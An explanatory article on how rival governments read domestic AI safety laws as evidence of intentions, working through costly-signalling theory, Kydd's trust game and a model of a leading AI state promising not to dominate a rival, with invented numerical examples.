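# Domestic AI safety choices as signals to rival governments

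## What a rival government can learn from domestic AI safety choices

A domestic AI safety choice is a government decision about the risks of artificial intelligence inside a state's own borders, such as a law, order or standard. A decision not to regulate also counts. Governments make these choices mostly for domestic reasons, such as protecting citizens, helping an industry or winning an election. Rival governments study the same choices to judge what the state intends to do with AI and whether it would keep a promise to limit it. The subject belongs partly to AI policy and partly to a much older branch of international relations, the study of how states judge each other's intentions.

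Rival governments have some reason to care about another state's AI safety choices. Several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a state with powerful AI might reassure others, argues that foreign governments could become extremely worried about what such systems mean for them. In the worst case, which the paper calls "trampling", the leading state uses a decisive advantage from AI to undermine another country's survival. It is deeply uncertain whether AI can give any state such an advantage, but governments routinely plan for uncertain threats.

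### One law, four inferences

Suppose a government passes a law that obliges AI developers to test their most capable models before release, and to report whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. In a rival capital, analysts have to write a short memo on what the law means. They might draw any of these conclusions:

- The government believes the danger is real.
- It will give up some speed in AI development to reduce the danger.
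- It can control its own companies.
- It does not seek dominance over the rival.

The law supports some of these inferences much better than others. The safest is that the government believes in the danger. If it thought biological misuse was not a real threat, it would have little reason to antagonize its own industry over it. Other explanations exist, since large companies sometimes like rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, but fear of the danger is the obvious one. But little follows from that belief, since even a government bent on dominating its neighbours doesn't want a terrorist releasing a plague in its capital. And people who take AI seriously as a danger often take it seriously as a source of power, so an official newly convinced of the risk may also be newly convinced that the country has to develop powerful AI first.

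The details of a safety rule help a rival judge whether the state will give up speed. If testing takes two weeks and runs alongside work the company would do anyway, it causes almost no delay. A rule that applies only at release leaves a developer free to train a larger model and use it in-house. If military programmes are exempt, the rule may miss the projects that worry the rival most. The rival would have much better evidence if a company held back a valuable model for months after poor test results.

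A rival can judge how much control a government has over its AI companies by watching how it enforces its rules. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a brief on AI and costly signals that private firms lead much of the innovation in AI and may have different incentives from the state that hosts them. Until a regulator has blocked a release or fined a firm for skipping safety tests, the rival's analysts know what the government wants but not whether it can make companies comply. Evidence of control can both reassure and worry the rival, because a state that can order a company to run safety tests can probably also order it to hand a model to the army.

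That leaves dominance, which is probably what the analysts' superiors care about most, and the law is close to worthless as evidence about it. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* (2024), by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, separates a domestic arena, where governments try to keep AI from harming their own citizens, from an international one, where they try to gain security from AI without alarming other governments more than they intend to. Brundage's domestic example is a requirement that companies assess whether a language model could help create biological weapons, which is almost exactly the law in question. The essay also lists what outsiders would need to be confident of before calling a developer benign. A good testing law can help show that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident and that its statements about risk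 are accurate. But outsiders would also need to know that the developer has no current plan to harm others on purpose, and that they would see a change of plan in time to act, and testing a chatbot's knowledge of biology is not evidence of either.

Domestic and international policy overlap in one way. Brundage notes that some domestic rules also protect people in other countries, especially against catastrophes that spill across borders. Such a law may well make a rival's citizens safer, but it would do so whatever its drafters thought of them, so the rival government can't infer the drafters' intentions from the benefit.

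Brandon Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, calls a general form of this problem issue ambiguity. An action can serve several goals, only some of which matter to the observer, who sees only the action. Yoder compares this to an algebraic expression with more than one unknown. China's push for maritime jurisdiction in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, control of commerce or national identity, and the United States would care a great deal about some of these and little about others. A state with hostile aims benefits from the confusion, since it would like its rival to take a law about terrorism at home as proof of goodwill towards other states.

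### Types, signals and promises

Scholars who model these situations reduce a state's hidden motives to a type, usually benign or hostile. In the standard setup, a benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who cooperates, while a hostile state prefers to exploit. For both, the worst outcome is to cooperate when the other does not. Each state knows its own type but has to guess the other's. Reassurance means trying to convince a rival that one's aims do not threaten it.

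Uncertainty about types alone can start an arms race between two states that would both rather avoid one. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this as the security dilemma, which Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), summarises as a situation in which any state's efforts to increase its own security decrease the security of others. One state arms out of fear, and its neighbour, who sees the weapons but not the motive, arms too. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defence is cheaper than attack, and particularly when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction seems hard to draw for AI because it is a general-purpose technology. A rival who sees a large new data centre cannot easily tell what its owners will use it for.

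A rival government learns little from a minister's speech about responsible AI, because the speech is cheap talk, a statement the speaker gives up nothing to make, whether it is true or false. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the usual reasoning. States with benign intentions and states with malign ones could equally well take an action that requires no sacrifice, so the action carries no credible information about the state's intentions. The standard remedy is a costly signal, one that a dishonest sender would lose a lot by sending or by going back on.

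Yoder stresses that a costly signal must impose a cost on a hypothetical dishonest sender, but need not impose any on an honest one. (CSET counts four kinds of cost.) So the analysts should ask whether the testing law would burden a hostile government more than a benign one. Mostly it would not, since both would face the same bill for tests and the same complaints from industry, and even a law that cost billions could fail to separate the two. Yoder also argues that measures that would really hurt a hostile state, such as cutting its forces, tend to leave a benign one more exposed as well. Benign states therefore hesitate to take them, which makes it easier for hostile states to pass as benign.

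Reassurance concerns a state's aims, while a credible commitment is a promise about future conduct that others expect the state to keep. A government can offer one without the other. A government with no hostile aims may be unable to hold its companies to an international limit, which makes its promise sincere but not worth much. A hostile government might keep a promise for years if its rival could detect and punish cheating. Evidence of how well a government controls its companies therefore matters even to a rival that has already made up its mind about the government's motives.

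### Signals and indices

Jervis's earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action that a state uses to change what another government believes, and a deceptive state can often send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is behaviour that informs an observer because, in Snyder's summary, it is too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. That is roughly right, but unlike a costly signal, an index may not be meant for any foreign audience, and this difference matters for domestic law.

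A testing law that legislators passed for domestic reasons is an index of this sort. They bargained over it with companies and voters, perhaps for years, and hardly thought about foreign analysts. Doing all that just to mislead a rival would be strange and laborious, so the law is fairly good evidence that the government believes the danger is real.

A domestic AI safety law is weak evidence about a government's intentions abroad, because a hostile government also has cities to protect and might well have passed the same law. The people who drafted it weren't looking for a measure that a hostile government would refuse.

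An index can lose its value once a state knows that rivals are watching it. A government that learns foreign analysts treat testing laws as a mark of good faith can pass one to impress them and enforce it loosely. An index is also useful only to observers who believe it is linked to the behavior they want to predict. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. An official who thinks that leaders start foreign conflicts to distract from trouble at home will treat riots in a rival's cities as a warning of aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will not. Analysts could disagree about a testing law in the same way, because the law doesn't show whether governments that are careful at home also tend to be careful abroad.

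### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps show how weak and strong evidence differ. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the analysts start with a 0.30 probability that the other government is benign. They think 80% of benign governments and 60% of hostile ones would pass a testing law. The probability that the government is benign and passes the law is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, and the probability that it is hostile and passes the law is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. If the law passes, the probability that the government is benign becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or about 0.36.

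Suppose the government instead accepts intrusive inspection of its AI facilities by the rival, which 50% of benign governments would do but only 5% of hostile ones. The same arithmetic gives a probability of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or about 0.81, that the government is benign. Inspection is far better evidence than the law, even though fewer benign governments would accept it, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely benign governments are to take a step relative to hostile ones. That ratio is 10 to 1 for inspection and 4 to 3 for the law.

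| What the analysts observe | Share of benign states | Share of hostile states | Probability of benign, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a testing law | 80% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Declines to pass one | 20% | 40% | 0.18 |
| Accepts intrusive inspection | 50% | 5% | 0.81 |
| Refuses inspection | 50% | 95% | 0.18 |

With these numbers, declining to pass the law lowers the estimate by about twice as much as passing it raises the estimate. When most governments of both types would do something, failing to do it reduces trust more than doing it increases trust.

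The example can also show how one law can be decent evidence of whether a government believes AI is dangerous but poor evidence of whether it is benign. Suppose the 80% and 60% arise as follows. Five in six benign governments believe AI is dangerous, and half of hostile ones do. Of the governments that believe it, 90% pass a testing law whatever their type; of those that don't, 30% pass one anyway for other reasons. The law raises the analysts' estimate that this government believes in the danger from 0.60 to about 0.82. But even if they then tapped a phone line and became certain of that belief, their estimate that the government was benign would reach only about 0.42. More evidence of the same kind, such as a second testing law or a stricter one, cannot raise that estimate any further unless it also distinguishes the two types in some other way.

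Real officials reason less neatly than this. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how the Carter and second-term Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's. The cases best fit what she calls selective attention. Leaders relied on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, including those from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies prioritized the military hardware they were used to counting.

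That theory predicts that officials who already distrust an adversary are likely to attribute its reassuring acts to economic or domestic political interests. They would often be right about the motive for a safety law, which gives them an easy reason not to change their minds. *Getting Your Message Across*, a Boston College dissertation, argues that credibility depends on whether the sender's leaders risk their own political position by loosening their control over domestic politics. On that view, a safety law that is popular with voters and tolerated by industry would do very little to reassure a rival.

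### Other choices, and the choice not to regulate

Besides requiring tests before release, a state may license AI systems, make developers report accidents or guard their models against theft, keep track of the chips in its data centres, pay for public testing facilities, make companies liable for harm, delay or cap large training runs, or restrict what its own armed forces do with AI. A rival can infer different things from these choices. A cap on training directly slows the state's AI development, if the state enforces it. Chip accounting is more relevant to control, because a government that doesn't know where its computing power is will struggle to limit its use. Restrictions on the armed forces are the most relevant to the question of dominance, but are probably among the hardest for an outsider to check.

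Governments also draw conclusions from inaction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that framing AI as an arms race leads every major player to profess support for responsible AI while deregulating at home and engaging only weakly abroad. A rival that accepts this argument has reason to treat a missing law as a sign of racing. But a government may also decline to regulate because it doubts the danger or thinks existing laws are enough, and sometimes the legislature is deadlocked. Deadlock is evidence that a government has weak control, but it is little evidence of its motives. CSET warns that states send some signals unintentionally, and that officials may misread a signal when they lack the context for it. A rival that mistakes a deadlock for a decision to race may speed up its own programme, which gives the first government a real reason to put off regulating.

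## Formal models of how states reassure each other

The testing law gave the rival's analysts little evidence about intentions because a hostile government could pass it about as easily as a benign one. Since the 1990s, political scientists have used game theory to work out which actions would hurt a hostile government more than a benign one, and when a benign government could bear the losses from taking them. Much of this work began with threats, where a state wants its rival to believe it will fight. The same tools apply to reassurance, though the results are less encouraging.

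### Four kinds of cost

Reiter (2025), in the introduction to a book on the subject, traces the basic idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s Schelling argued that a state can make its commitments more believable by tying its own hands, making it harder to back out.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares two ways leaders can signal their intentions, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by creating audience costs, the political price of breaking a public promise. For example, a president who promises on television to defend an ally will look weak or dishonest if the ally is attacked and the president doesn't help. A leader sinks costs by spending money upfront that can't be recovered, for instance by mobilizing troops.

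Tying hands imposes an audience cost only on bluffers, because a leader who means to keep the promise never incurs it. A sunk cost falls on honest and dishonest leaders alike, so it deters bluffers only if they gain less from the spending than honest leaders do. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. Tying hands changes what a leader will later want to do, while sinking costs mostly reveals what the leader already wanted.

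In Fearon's model, leaders who signal by tying hands or sinking costs never bluff, meaning they never send the signal and then back down when a rival challenges them. Tying hands creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does, because a leader whose hands are tied cannot easily back down if the rival refuses to yield, but leaders still do better on average by tying hands. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real case.

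Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's pair differ in two respects at once. Sunk costs fall now, and the sender pays them whatever it does afterwards. Tied-hands costs fall later, and only if the sender goes back on its word. Treating these as separate questions gives four possibilities:

| | Later conduct makes no difference | Later conduct changes the cost |
|---|---|---|
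| Cost falls now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Cost falls later | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

Installment costs are fixed costs that a state commits to paying in the future. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but guarding the weapons and paying the staff are costs that continue for as long as it stays open. Quek estimates that one such base costs about $260 million a year to maintain, while the special infrastructure for holding nuclear weapons at existing airbases in Western Europe cost $384 million in total. A rival judging this signal has to guess whether the payments will continue. Sometimes they are bound to, because dismantling what was built would cost more than keeping it. If the sender can stop paying, it has to back up the signal with something else, such as a public promise.

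The sender pays reducible costs up front but can recover them by doing what it said it would do. A state that buys weapons before a war has prepaid part of the cost of fighting, and benefits only if it fights. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. This reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war, and so made the threat more believable, though it did nothing to help win one. To make a promise of restraint believable in the same way, a state would need to spend money that pays off only if it stays restrained. Converting an arms factory to make tractors might qualify, provided that converting it back is expensive.

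Most real actions combine several of these costs. Troop mobilization, the textbook example of a sunk cost, also improves a state's chances of winning and usually happens in public, which creates audience costs. The four categories are mainly useful for separating the different costs in such cases.

### Kydd's trust game

A government needs to know how big a signal has to be, as well as what kind of cost it carries. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) presents a model of reassurance that helps determine the necessary size. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the game with simple numbers.

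Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Their payoffs depend on their type:

| Outcome | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to a hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A hostile player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. A benign player wants to match the other's choice, so it has to guess whether the other is benign or hostile. Its trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to the other being benign.

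Suppose they play only once, and the benign player expects a benign rival to cooperate. Cooperating then gives it an expected 2*t* − (1 − *t*), and defecting gives it *t*, so it cooperates only if *t* is at least 1/2. In this simplest form of the security dilemma, two benign players both defect and get nothing when *t* is below 1/2, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

Kydd's solution is to add a smaller first round. Its payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, so α = 0.5 halves the stakes. Both players choose at the same time, see what the other did, revise their trust in each other and then play again at full stakes.

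Ideally, benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones don't, which reveals each player's type. A benign player then cooperates in the second round only if both players cooperated in the first. This outcome is stable only if neither type can gain by behaving like the other.

Take the benign player first. If it cooperates and the rival is benign, it gets 2α now and 2 later. If the rival is hostile, it loses α now and gets nothing later. If it defects instead, it gets α from a benign rival, who will then take it for a hostile player and defect in the second round. So it cooperates when

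*t*(2α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α ≥ *t*α, which for *t* below 1/2 simplifies to α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

A hostile player that defects straight away can expect 2*t*α, because it exploits the rival only if the rival is benign. If it pretends to be benign, it gets α now and 2 later from a benign rival, and loses α to a hostile one. It defects honestly, so to speak, when

2*t*α ≥ *t*(α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α, which simplifies to α ≥ 2*t*.

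Putting the two together, only benign players cooperate in the first round when

**2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).**

With trust at 0.2, the types separate only if the first round's stakes are between 0.40 and 0.67 times the second's. With trust at 0.1, the range is 0.20 to 0.25. With trust at one third, it is 0.67 to 2, which also fits Yoder and Haynes's predictions. They predict that the types separate at stakes of 0.8 and 1, but not at 0.6 or at 2, where a benign player is exactly indifferent.

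The expected payoffs over both rounds, with trust at 0.2, show what goes wrong outside the range:

| First-round stakes (α) | Benign player: cooperates first / defects first | Hostile player: cooperates first / defects first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.12 | Hostile players have reason to pretend |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only benign players cooperate |
| 0.8 | 0.08 / 0.16 | −0.08 / 0.32 | Benign players don't dare |

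If the first step is too small, hostile states sometimes cooperate so they can exploit the other side later, and benign states rightly treat cooperation as limited evidence of good intentions. If it is too large, benign states won't risk it, and everybody defects in both rounds.

In this game, the right first step gets smaller as trust falls. When the rival is more likely to be hostile, a large step is riskier for a benign player. A small step is also enough to deter a hostile player from faking goodwill, because it is less likely to find a benign player to exploit in the second round.

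### The argument over the first step

Offensive realists, who hold that great powers have to assume the worst about each other, think that no such first step exists in practice. Yoder and Haynes call this objection the Goldilocks problem. When states feel insecure, any gesture large enough to reveal their intentions is too dangerous even for a benign state. When they feel secure enough to make one, a hostile state can safely make it too, and will cooperate until a better opportunity comes along.

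*Intentions in Great Power Politics* (Rosato, 2021) defends a broad version of this pessimism, arguing that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that others have benign intentions, because the information they would need is extraordinarily hard to get. The book extends the argument even to states with a reputation for mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. In *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), four scholars, including Kydd, replied to an earlier article by Rosato.

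Kydd answers the Goldilocks problem by arguing that benign states can find a suitable signal "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Benign and hostile states lose the same amount if they cooperate and the rival does not. But a hostile state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit the rival, which a benign state doesn't want anyway. A benign state is therefore always willing to risk a little more than a hostile one, so there is a step that only the benign state would take.

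As a point of logic, Kydd seems to be right. The upper limit in the formula is above the lower one for any level of trust greater than zero. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states, although it might still describe how real people behave. (In their laboratory tests, players cooperated much less than the model predicts.)

The formula still partly supports the pessimists. The width of the range is 4*t*²/(1 − 2*t*), so at low levels of trust, halving trust cuts the range to roughly a quarter. At *t* = 0.05, the stakes of the first step must be between 0.100 and 0.111 of the later stakes. Suppose a government believes trust stands at 0.1 and aims for the middle of the range, 0.225. If trust is really 0.12, the step is too small to put off a hostile state. If trust is really 0.08, the step is too large for a benign one. No government can measure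 a rival's trust to within two percentage points, and real concessions, such as signing a treaty or withdrawing a division, are hard to fine-tune.

A state can avoid this upper limit by choosing a first step that its rival can't exploit. The limit exists only because a benign player fears losing α to a hostile one in the first round, and many domestic policies carry no such risk. "The Domestic Sources of International Trust", by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and coauthors, makes this argument. According to Penn State's summary, *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, domestic policies can reveal something about a state's intentions without exposing it to an untrustworthy rival, and they are often more useful for building trust than steps such as arms reductions. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus likewise argue that leaders' choices at home can affect their reputations abroad, perhaps as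 much as their past foreign policy does.

Suppose the first round of Kydd's game is replaced with a domestic reform that, whatever the rival does, lowers a hostile government's payoff by *c* and leaves a benign government's payoff unchanged. A hostile government expects to gain 2*t* by fooling the rival in the second round, so it refuses the reform if *c* is more than 2*t*. A benign government accepts the reform however large *c* is. This removes the original game's upper limit on the size of the signal, so a dramatic reform works at least as well as a modest one, even between states that deeply distrust each other.

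But the reform must burden a hostile government more than a benign one. Suppose both would lose the same amount, *c*. Both also expect to gain 2*t* from winning the rival's trust, because mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a benign government and exploitation is worth 2 to a hostile one. If one type would accept the loss, so would the other, so a testing law that burdens both equally can't separate them.

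### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Yoder argues that states face three difficulties in signaling goodwill that they do not face in signaling toughness.

The first, the power shift problem, is that a state that shows restraint while stronger rivals constrain it may behave differently once it has outgrown them. A rising state with hostile aims also has a reason to cooperate for now, because open hostility would lead others to contain it. Yoder writes that in the early 2000s China had not yet shown much desire to overturn the existing order. Some observers pointed out that this proved little, since cooperation would have helped even a hostile China avoid containment and keep its economy growing.

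To show the effect in Kydd's game, suppose a rising hostile state expects to gain *G*, instead of 2, from exploitation in the second round, because it will be stronger by then. The first step now has to be at least *t* × *G* to deter it from imitating a benign state, while the most that a benign state will risk stays the same. With trust at 0.1, no step meets both conditions once *G* exceeds 2.5. So a rise of just over 25% in the value of future exploitation breaks Kydd's guarantee that a suitable first step always exists. The guarantee depends on a hostile state gaining no more from successful deception than a benign state gains from honest cooperation.

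Threats don't have this weakness. A rising state that is ready to fight today will only become more ready as it grows, so its growth, if anything, makes its threats more believable.

States can still reassure each other when power is shifting. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that responds to a rising one with limited containment, short of war. If a hostile riser expects some opposition even if it cooperates, it gains less by pretending, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In terms of the adapted game, containment lowers *G*. Yoder also mentions that the declining state could pull back from a region and see what the riser does with its new freedom. Both policies are hard to explain to voters, and the second could go badly wrong.

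The second difficulty is that honest senders usually lose something by sending reassuring signals too. A state that wants to look tough can often tie its hands without losing anything, since it intends to carry out the threat. Promises of restraint are harder to make binding. Hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and publics tend to punish concessions more than shows of strength. Allies might punish the leader instead, but only if they object to the broken promise and the leader needs their support. Kydd has suggested that leaders could bind themselves by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, but Yoder replies that this would also tie their hands against dangerous third parties.

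Timing is also a problem, because reassurance mostly takes place over the long run. Fearon thought that hand-tying works less well over the long run than in a crisis, since leaders and circumstances change and a promise may not bind later leaders.

The remaining option is sunk costs, which are also less attractive here than in a confrontation. A state that buys tanks to show resolve at least ends up with the tanks, while one that scraps them to show goodwill ends up weaker against everyone. Arms control has the same problem. A hostile state might also sign a treaty that treats both sides equally, so an informative treaty has to favour the other side, and then even a benign state has reason to refuse. An honest state sacrifices nothing by buying defensive weapons if defence is the more efficient choice anyway, but then many hostile states would buy them too.

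The third difficulty, issue ambiguity, is a smaller problem in a confrontation, because each state wants the other to know which issues it cares about most. Those are the issues on which it hopes for concessions. Yoder cites a model by Robert Trager in which even cheap talk about priorities is informative, because a state that calls one issue vital reduces its chance of winning on another. In the 1960s, for example, the United States indicated that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

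In reassurance, by contrast, a hostile state wants to obscure its priorities. It will attribute its threatening acts to whatever issue the rival cares about least. Nazi Germany told the Allies in the 1930s that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. But honest states also have local grievances, and a rival that treats each one as a plan for domination will often be wrong. In the late 19th century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere. After these were settled in the United States' favour, the two countries found their goals compatible on most larger questions.

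AI safety laws are especially open to this kind of doubt. Besides fearing terrorists or wanting to please large firms, a government might require tests to protect children, calm voters who fear for their jobs or stop chatbots from criticizing officials. A rival can't infer from any of these motives whether the state would use powerful AI to coerce it, and the government's own explanation is cheap talk.

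Actions that look unfriendly can also have other motives. A state that subsidizes enormous data centres can say that it wants economic growth, and one that exempts its armed forces from a safety law can say that it has to protect military secrets, and either explanation may well be true.

Analysts could narrow down a government's motives by looking for provisions that benefit nobody at home. A rule that gives foreign officials access to a company's test results wins few votes and irritates the company, so a government that adopts it probably cares what foreigners think. But a hostile rival could exploit the rule, since spies may be able to use the access meant for inspectors. A purely domestic law is safe to pass even when trust is very low because it gives rivals no such access, but this also makes it harder to tell whether the law was meant to reassure them. It's not clear that any law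 could avoid both problems entirely.

### What the models can and cannot establish

A model can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Offensive realists claimed that rational states in an anarchic world must always assume the worst, and Kydd's game is a counterexample. The game is not evidence that any two states have ever built trust this way, or that doing so would be easy.

The game doesn't predict that the players will try to reassure each other, because it has another equilibrium, at every level of trust and every size of first step, in which both defect in both rounds. If each expects the other to defect, cooperating first only brings a loss. Kydd, like Yoder and Haynes, sets this outcome aside because players who trust each other enough are unlikely to settle on it when a more profitable one is available. That seems fair when trust is high, but less obviously so for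 two governments that have spent decades expecting the worst of each other.

The exact numbers shouldn't be taken as advice either. If the loss from cooperating with a defector is −2 instead of −1, the range at *t* = 0.2 moves from 0.40–0.67 to about 0.22–0.29. These ranges don't overlap, so a government that misjudged the loss from betrayal could easily choose a first step of the wrong size. Nobody knows the real payoffs for AI, and even experts in the same country disagree about how much a lead is worth.

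The players are also much simpler than governments. Because there are only two types of player, a single successful first step raises trust from 0.1 to certainty. A real analyst would still wonder whether the other government was an intermediate type that would cooperate for ten years and then stop. Each player keeps the same motives between rounds and controls everything done in its name, whereas elections can bring in a government with different motives, and some governments can't control their AI companies.

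Yoder and Haynes distinguish between two meanings of credibility. A signal is objectively credible if benign states are more likely to send it than hostile ones, which a formal model can establish, given the payoffs. It is subjectively credible if the officials who receive it change their minds. Formal models assume that players update their beliefs rationally, but the leaders in Yarhi-Milo's archival research sometimes ignored costly signals.

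## Formal models of restraint in an AI race

In Kydd's game, a benign state that trusts the wrong rival in the first round can protect itself in the second. But if the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, there may be no second round, and a frightened government might attack while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, models what the leading state could promise to prevent this. Other researchers have modelled the race itself, and their results help show whether one side's caution makes the other more careful or tempts it to overtake.

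### A promise not to dominate

Patell and Guest imagine two states. State A, which stands for the United States, will soon have AI that gives it a decisive advantage, and State B can prevent this only by attacking first. A is either restrained or aggressive, and B doesn't know which. The game has three steps:

1. A promises not to use its advantage to dominate B, and attaches a cost *m* to the promise.
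2. B sees the promise and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side *c*.
3. If B has not attacked, A gains its advantage and decides whether to dominate B.

If A dominates B, B loses V_B, which is more than it would lose in a war. An aggressive A gains V_D from domination, while a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves B alone, both get zero.

Suppose first that *m* is a penalty that A incurs only if it breaks its promise, which Fearon calls tying hands. An aggressive A then gets V_D − *m* from domination, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least V_D. When the penalty is that large, both types make the promise and keep it. This is a pooling outcome, so B never learns whether A is aggressive, but it has no reason to attack either type.

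In an example with invented numbers, each side loses 10 in a war, B loses 100 if A dominates it, and an aggressive A gains 50 from domination. B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is aggressive. Without a promise from A, B expects to lose 0.30 × 100 = 30 by waiting, which is more than it would lose in a war, so it attacks. A penalty of 30 for breaking a promise doesn't help, because an aggressive A would still gain 20 from domination. Once the penalty reaches 50, A no longer gains from domination, and B can safely wait.

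Other kinds of cost work less well. The table shows what an aggressive A ends up with under each of Quek's four kinds of cost when *m* is 60.

| Kind of cost | B attacks | A dominates B | A keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands (a penalty for breaking the promise) | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Reducible (a deposit that A recovers by keeping the promise) | −70 | −10 | 0 |
| Sunk (paid at once) | −70 | −10 | −60 |
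| Installment (paid later in any case) | −10 | −10 | −60 |

With a sunk or installment cost, an aggressive A is always 50 better off dominating B than leaving it alone, because the cost is the same either way. B also can't learn much from A's willingness to bear the cost. A restrained A would accept a cost of at most 10, which is what it would lose in the war it wants to avoid. An aggressive A would accept up to 60, because being trusted lets it avoid the war (worth 10) and then dominate B (worth 50). Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one.

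Tied hands don't separate the types either. An aggressive A can always copy a restrained A's promise, because at worst it has to keep the promise and gets zero, which is better than a war.

Patell and Guest do find a separating outcome when they change one assumption. Suppose an aggressive A loses *r* if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will build powerful AI of its own. With tied hands, if *r* is at least *c* and the penalty is at least V_D + *c*, only a restrained A will make the promise. In the example, *r* has to be at least 10 and the penalty at least 60. A large enough reducible cost can also separate the types under this assumption, but sunk and installment costs still can't. The separating outcome isn't obviously desirable, because B learns A's type only by attacking every A that refuses to promise, whereas B learns nothing from the pooling outcome but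 there is no war.

### Power shifts and type shifts

The condition that *m* must be at least V_D is probably very hard to meet. AI makes the power shift problem much worse than it is for an ordinary rising state, since a government with a decisive advantage could gain far more than any penalty could take away. If V_D is 80 in the example, a penalty of 50 is too small. Patell and Guest add that AI could make a country so rich that a penalty that looks enormous today would seem trivial by the time it fell due.

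Reputational penalties may also shrink just when B needs them. Voters are still unlikely to punish a broken promise to an adversary, and a state with a decisive advantage may no longer depend on the foreign governments that would punish it. The penalty would probably not fall to zero, because a country might prefer prosperity and friends to ruling the world as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest doubt that the remaining penalty would be enough.

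A's type may also shift, so that a government that was sincere when it made the promise is aggressive by the time it has to keep it. This could happen through an ordinary change of leader, but overwhelming power might itself change a government's aims. No official has ever held that much power, so none has had the chance to show how they would handle it.

In the formal version, a restrained A turns aggressive with probability *p* before the third step. B waits only if *p* × V_B is no more than *c*, so in the example *p* can be at most 10%. This assumes that an A that turns aggressive will dominate B. But a penalty of at least V_D would stop a newly aggressive government as well as an old one. So a change of type seems most dangerous when the penalty was already too small, when the new government wants domination more than the old one did, or when the new government can cancel the penalty.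 Penalties set by domestic law are vulnerable to cancellation because a new government can often repeal the law.

Reducible costs avoid some of these difficulties. A could deposit valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it dominates B. The penalty would then not depend on whether voters or foreign governments are angry. The deposit must still be worth at least V_D to A, and A must not be able to take it back by force.

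Patell and Guest also propose "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination impossible, or at least extremely difficult, whereas a penalty only makes it less attractive. A might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. If B were certain of such a guarantee, it wouldn't matter how much A would gain from domination or who governed A.

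But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. B would have to check every system it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. A harmless system might also help invent a weapon that A could use without the system's help, or help build a successor without the same limits.

### What a safety rule changes

The example so far assumes B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think restraint is much more feasible under milder and more realistic assumptions. B may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A will be the one to get it, or that A would want to use it. Each doubt lowers what B expects to lose by waiting. If B gives A only a 30% chance of gaining the advantage, its expected loss in the example falls from 30 to 0.30 × 0.30 × 100 = 9. That is less than the cost of war, so B waits even without a promise. If B puts the chance at 40%, its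 expected loss is 12, and A only has to persuade B that the probability of aggression is 24% instead of 30%. B may also expect to catch up eventually, and then A's promise only has to hold until it does.

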